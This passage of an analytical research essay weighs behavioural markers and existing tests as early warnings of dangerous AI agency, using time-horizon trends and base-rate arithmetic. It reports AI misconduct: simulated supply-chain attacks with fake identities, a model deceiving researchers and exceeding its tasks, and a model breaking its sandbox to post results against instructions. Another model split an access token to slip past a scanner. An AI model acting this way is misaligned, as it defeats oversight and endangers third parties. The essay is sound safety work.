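A developer could try a more direct test by fine-tuning a checkpoint slightly away from some behaviour, resuming normal training and timing how long the behaviour takes to return. If this time increased steadily from one checkpoint to the next, that would suggest the behaviour was losing stability, but it would not show what new behaviour would replace it.

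### Time horizons and lead time

To estimate how much notice a marker would give, we need a measure of capability that runs from weak systems to strong ones. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR has people attempt each task, usually about four times, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each model:

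ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t).

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The constant α is larger for more capable models, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half gives a horizon of 2^(α/β).

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). If a marker appears when the horizon is H₁, and the danger begins at H₂, then

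lead time = doubling time × log₂(H₂ ÷ H₁).

At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 1 hour to 27 hours (4.75 doublings) would take about 17 months. It actually took about 20 months because progress was slower at first. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024, and 135 days in 2025 up to August.

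The next table is based on the purely illustrative assumption that serious danger begins when a system can do a month of skilled work (167 hours) by itself.

| Horizon when the marker appears | Doubling every 6.9 months (historical rate) | Every 3.6 months | Every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 92 months | 48 months | 24 months |
| 1 hour | 51 months | 27 months | 13 months |
| 27 hours | 18 months | 9 months | 5 months |

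On these assumptions, a marker that first appears in today's best models would give less than a year of warning. The last column may be reasonable, since *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Some of that speed-up is presumably already in the 3.6-month figure, so the estimate alone doesn't justify halving it.

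The 17-month figure is also rough because the two horizons were measured on different sets of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimates for existing models shifted, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. The November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, so part of the apparent rise from 1 hour to 27 could come from the change in tasks.

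Even within one set of tasks, equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the formula gives both the same lead time. They also note that the human times for 29% of the tasks are expert estimates, because METR had no valid measurements for them.

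ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long tasks take humans changes the doubling time by less than 10% but could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would cancel out of the ratio if it affected both horizons equally, but would add or remove about four months if it affected only one. Sampling error can be larger for the longest horizons. The 12-hour estimate that Cotra discusses had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is 3.6 doublings wide, or 13 months at the current rate.

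A larger uncertainty is whether benchmark tasks resemble the work that would make a system dangerous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. A 33-fold difference is five doublings of the horizon, or another 18 months. Other evidence shows models lagging on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real research work, and none met the standard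 that Epoch AI, a research institute, sets for its employees.

Naam's correction shouldn't apply equally to every dangerous capability. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack on a computer system has worked, so reinforcement learning suits that skill well. Benchmark horizons may be nearly right for it, but they probably overstate an AI's ability to run a secret project over several months.

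Paid work gives a check that doesn't depend on task length. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often judges find agents' work on real freelance projects at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That rise took 13 months, though someone who saw the first figure could reasonably have expected years of notice before agents did a large share of such projects well. Anthropic's table also gives about 21% for two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the notice people get depends on which model they watch, even among one developer's models.

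### What there is still time to detect

Public models are already broadly competent, so a marker of basic goal pursuit can no longer warn that agency is coming to AI in general. It can still warn about a particular model, because each new model starts as a base model with language and knowledge, and reinforcement learning then makes it better at acting. The o3 checkpoints became more inclined to please the grader during reinforcement learning, when there was still time to change the training.

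Developers have little time to respond to a marker within a single model's training run. Suppose an unwanted goal first becomes detectable in week 4 of a ten-week run. If the developer tests a checkpoint every two weeks and each test takes a week, the result could arrive as late as week 7, leaving three weeks to respond. Monthly testing could leave only one week.

Outside evaluators get even less warning. METR's observations on an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September 2026, and METR (2026) published them on 9 November. It judged the model substantially better than an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers. Such a test should also be finished before the first serious use inside the company, rather than by the public release, since a model could misuse its access to the company's systems before any customer sees it.

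Markers may also help with kinds of agency that today's systems show rarely or not at all, such as an agent that keeps learning what to pursue over months of use without its developer's involvement, or a team of agents that continues with a shared goal after the operator cancels it. Developers can build tests for these now and run them on every model, so that they have negative results to compare with the first positive one. They can't yet calculate a lead time for either, because nobody knows how capable such a system would have to be to do serious harm.

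## Testing a marker against the warning measures already in use

Developers already test directly for unauthorised behaviour, without relying on any theory of how agency evolved. A marker from animal research is worth adding only if it gives a warning sooner than those tests or detects something they miss. A validation study could test this by checking whether the marker predicts later harmful behaviour in models that were not used to develop it.

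### What laboratories and governments measure now

Dangerous capability evaluations test whether a model can do something harmful if it tries, and alignment tests check whether it misbehaves when it gets the chance. Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which set thresholds and list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Some of this now has legal force. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act.

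The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes the UK's newest test of autonomous capability, a practice network called Zero Energy that imitates a company's. The network's design went through a security review, and nobody deliberately left a way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models solved the test by themselves, with their safeguards off. In May, the institute had reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster.

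An alignment test from September comes closer to dangerous agency. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute gave GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity evaluation before the model's public release and recorded whether it attacked anything outside that task. Language models simulated the whole scenario, so no action affected the real world. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model carried out supply-chain attacks, which spread harm through software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations. It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. It took unauthorised actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. The institute had turned off the filters that block such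 actions because it wanted to see what the model would attempt without them.

In December 2025 the UK government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Controlled experiments had found only early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy. The tests differ, so the two results don't establish a trend. A model might also attack more freely if it guesses that a simulation isn't real. But the institute ran this test because AI systems had recently attacked real, out-of-bounds targets during other cyber evaluations, so such guesses can't fully explain the attacks.

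Models can also reach capability thresholds quickly. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity covers models that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, described preliminary evidence that Astra might reach this level. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did (*Path to Astra*), and it released the model that month. It had strengthened its monitoring in the meantime, which took about 20% extra computing according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

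### The nearest existing threshold for agency

Most thresholds in safety frameworks concern skills, such as helping to make a weapon, but Google DeepMind has one that is closer to agency. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) described two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which roughly means working out what would serve a goal. Version 3.1 (April 2026) replaced them with a single level.

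| Version | Level | When a model reaches it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | It has enough situational awareness and stealth that it might significantly undermine human control if developers add no safeguards | Automated monitoring of its written reasoning in high-stakes internal use |
| 3.0 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Developers can't detect or rule out that risk even when they monitor its outputs | None yet; a subject for research |
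| 3.1 | Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level | Almost the same wording as the old Level 1 | Periodic assessments of the remaining risk, with monitoring or other safeguards if it is unacceptable |

In the current text, situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting it runs in, and stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reaches the level when its instrumental reasoning gives it enough of both that, "absent additional mitigations, we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". The threshold therefore depends partly on the evaluators, who might be unable to rule out the danger in a harmless model if their tests are poor.

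The old Level 2 has no direct successor. The higher levels in the same part of the framework now concern how far AI speeds up or automates AI research, a capability a model could have without any unauthorised goal.

The framework also provides less advance notice for stealth than for other dangers. For its "critical" levels, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds slightly below the level itself, in case a model reaches it before the next full assessment. The stealth level is only a "tracked" level, which covers significant but not severe harm. Early warning evaluations measure how close a model is to it, but Google DeepMind does not promise to set an alert threshold. Reaching the level also does not stop further development, as the conditions for accepting the risk of misbehaviour apply to external release and high-risk internal use.

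A marker could help with one of those conditions. Google DeepMind can accept a model that has reached the level if it judges the model very unlikely to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. A good test of what a model pursues would directly inform that judgement, but a positive-only marker would not, because Google DeepMind needs evidence that those propensities are absent. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

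### A test that stopped a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that, in internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

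These are close to the definition of dangerous agency, and OpenAI found them by watching what the model did, without needing a theory about what kind of mind it had. OpenAI also gave up a lot by making the decision, since GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without help. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

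We can't tell whether the alarm was correct, because the model never went into general use. The case also doesn't show how bad a result has to be to stop a release. The UK institute had found unauthorised behaviour in GPT-6 Astra too, and OpenAI released that model with extra safeguards.

### What direct tests miss

OpenAI had already learned that a model can pass its tests and then misbehave. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods. In one task, its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system. Under the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, participants were to post results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results to GitHub. Earlier models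 had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole token. The model described this openly in its reasoning and in comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that checked actions one at a time. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

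A marker might have helped here if it had measured something the short tests did not, such as how hard the model would work to get around an obstacle. But a direct test of persistence in longer tasks would have measured that too, and OpenAI could write one as soon as it knew what to look for. A marker is more likely to be useful when nobody yet knows what to look for.

Capability tests have a related weakness in that they may not give warning of a sudden jump. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 for help with biology, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its higher biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with that decision but asks what number would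 have changed it. The scores rise a little with each model, and he expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining failures and cause a sudden jump. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

This doubt is reasonable for any test that adds up partial successes, and the sudden appearance of learning in Avida suggests that it also applies to behavioural markers.

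### A validation study

Suppose researchers want to validate the grader gap, the measure of reward-seeking that comes closest to the rat tests of goal-directed action. A study could go as follows:

1. Fix the predictions in advance. The researchers publish the marker, the score that counts as positive, the harmful behaviour and the date on which they will look for it. For example, they might predict that a checkpoint with a gap above 30 points will, after four more weeks of training, get around a security block at least once in 200 long tasks on a sealed network.
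2. Score a series of checkpoints. They might take six from each of ten training runs, at several companies. The people who score the marker should not know how the later versions behaved.
3. Record the competing predictors. At each checkpoint, they also measure general capability and run the alignment tests that developers already use.
4. Fit two forecasts on some of the runs, one with the marker and one without it.
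5. Compare both forecasts on runs that the researchers held back, preferably from companies whose models they did not use in step 4.

A simple forecast for step 4 is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b·C + d·D + m·M,

where p is the chance of the harmful behaviour, C is general capability, D is the result of the existing alignment tests and M is the marker. The study estimates a, b, d and m from the data. The forecast without the marker leaves out the last term.

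General capability has to be in the formula because it can make a useless marker look good. In this invented example, the marker adds nothing:

| Checkpoints | Dangerous among those with the marker | Dangerous among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable | 1 of 20 (5%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| More capable | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |

Overall, checkpoints with the marker are two and a half times as likely to be dangerous as those without it. Within each capability row, the two groups are equally likely to be dangerous. The overall difference arises because the marker is more common in capable models, which a developer could have identified with an ordinary benchmark. This could easily happen with markers of planning or flexible learning, since both abilities probably improve along with general skill.

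For step 5, the researchers can score each forecast by its squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the checkpoint became dangerous and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the ordinary tests give a 10% chance that a checkpoint will become dangerous, and adding the marker raises the forecast to 30%. If the checkpoint becomes dangerous, the error falls from 0.81 to 0.49. If it doesn't, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.09. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the average error only if more than 20% of such checkpoints become dangerous.

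The result would support the marker if it improved forecasts for most of the companies held back, weeks before the direct tests turned positive. It would count against the marker if the improvement disappeared once the formula included capability, or appeared only in the model family on which researchers developed the marker. There is already some reason to worry that the improvement would be limited to one family, since vigji did not find the o3 result in Olmo 3. A marker that worked but turned positive at the same time as the direct tests could still serve as a cross-check, though not as an earlier warning.

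OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Scores from a validated marker at each checkpoint could be part of that documentation.

### Why the study would be hard

Sixty checkpoints are not sixty independent cases, because those from the same run resemble each other. A standard correction is

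effective number = n ÷ (1 + (k − 1)·ρ),

where n is the number of checkpoints, k is the number per run and ρ is the correlation between checkpoints from one run. With ten runs, six checkpoints each and a correlation of 0.8, the sixty are worth only twelve independent ones. Even that may be generous, since different companies train on much of the same text and sometimes on one another's outputs.

Serious misbehaviour is also rare. If 5% of checkpoints become dangerous, a study of sixty will include about three dangerous ones, and it would take about 200 checkpoints to get ten. If the marker then detected eight of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from 44% to 97%, even if the ten were independent.

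Researchers could choose a milder and more common outcome, such as getting around a block in a simulation, but would then have to show that it predicts serious harm. Or they could train models to have an unwanted goal, as Højmark and colleagues did to check their method. This would provide as many positive cases as the budget allows, though a deliberately trained goal may be easier to detect than one that developed on its own.

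Training against the marker can also make it useless as a warning. Such training can help, since OpenAI found that when its model improved on tests derived from real incidents, it also behaved more safely in use. But once a developer has trained a model until the marker disappears, a clean result could mean that the unwanted goal is gone or only that it no longer shows on this test. Choosing among finished versions by their marker scores causes a weaker form of the same problem. Developers should therefore keep at least one test out of both training and selection. They should also keep its materials out of the training data, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

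Acting on warnings creates another gap in the data. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its tests raised an alarm, so nobody will learn what the model would have done in general use. If developers shelve every model with a positive result, researchers can never count the false alarms. Researchers could reduce this problem by continuing to study shelved models in sealed environments, where they can let the predicted behaviour happen. The plan should also specify whether safeguards will be on, because a filter may make a dangerous model look harmless by blocking what it tries to do.

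### How many alarms would be real

Suppose the study succeeds and finds a marker that detects 80% of dangerous checkpoints and gives a false alarm on 10% of harmless ones. Suppose also that 5% of checkpoints are dangerous. Among 1,000 checkpoints:

- 50 are dangerous, and the marker detects 40 of them.
- 950 are harmless, and the marker gives a false alarm on 95 of them.
- There are 135 alarms, of which 40, or about 30%, are correct.

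If only 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, about 7% of the same marker's warnings would be correct. Nobody knows the real share of dangerous checkpoints, and it will probably change as models and training methods change.

A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. The developer can either require both tests to be positive before acting or act when either one is.

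| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous checkpoints caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Both tests are positive | 32 | about 10 | 77% |
| At least one of two is positive | 48 | about 181 | 21% |

Requiring both tests to trigger makes alarms far more reliable but misses 18 dangerous checkpoints instead of 10. The gain in reliability shrinks if the tests share some errors. Suppose half of the harmless checkpoints that trigger the first test also trigger the second, perhaps because both tests respond to vivid descriptions of scheming in the prompts. There would then be about 48 false alarms, and only 40% of alarms would be correct. A marker that measures something the existing tests don't, such as internal activity, could therefore be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that measures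 the same thing as they do.

Running the contrastive belief experiment second would require less fine-tuning. The experiment took 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, so running it on all 1,000 checkpoints would take 36,000 models. Running it only on the 135 that had already failed a test requiring less compute would take 4,860. The two tests together would catch the same 32 dangerous checkpoints in either order.

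### What response an alarm would justify

A response is worth its cost if

chance that the checkpoint is dangerous > cost of the response ÷ harm it would prevent.

If a pause in training costs £10 million and would prevent £50 million of harm from a dangerous model, the developer should pause when the chance is above 20%. With the two tests above, run one after the other, reasonable responses might look like this:

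| Result | Chance that the checkpoint is dangerous | Response |
|---|---|---|
| First test negative | 1% | Keep the normal safeguards and test the next checkpoint |
| First positive, second not yet run | 30% | Hold any wider release, cut off internet access and run the second test |
| First positive, second negative | 9% | Resume, with closer monitoring |
| Both positive | 77% | Pause training and look for the cause |

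After a negative second test, the chance is still higher than the initial 5%, so the developer should not dismiss the alarm. The right response also depends on the size of the possible harm. If it were £2 billion, a pause would be worthwhile at any chance above 0.5%. The chance is higher than that even for a checkpoint that passed the first test, so neither test could change the decision. The developer would need a better test or a cheaper precaution.

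Many false alarms are acceptable when the response to each one causes little disruption. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks pauses the session and prompts the user to review it, and the user can let the work continue if nothing is wrong. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative but has since been tuning it to interrupt people less. Cancelling a model is much more drastic, and a 30% chance that the alarm is right would rarely justify it without further evidence.

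If a marker is to support expensive decisions, researchers should lower its false alarm rate before raising its detection rate. Raising detection from 80% to 100% would increase the share of alarms that are correct only from 30% to 34%. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% would increase it to 81%, and a single positive test would then justify a pause in the £50 million example. The marker would still miss ten of every fifty dangerous checkpoints, so a negative result would not be a good reason to remove safeguards.
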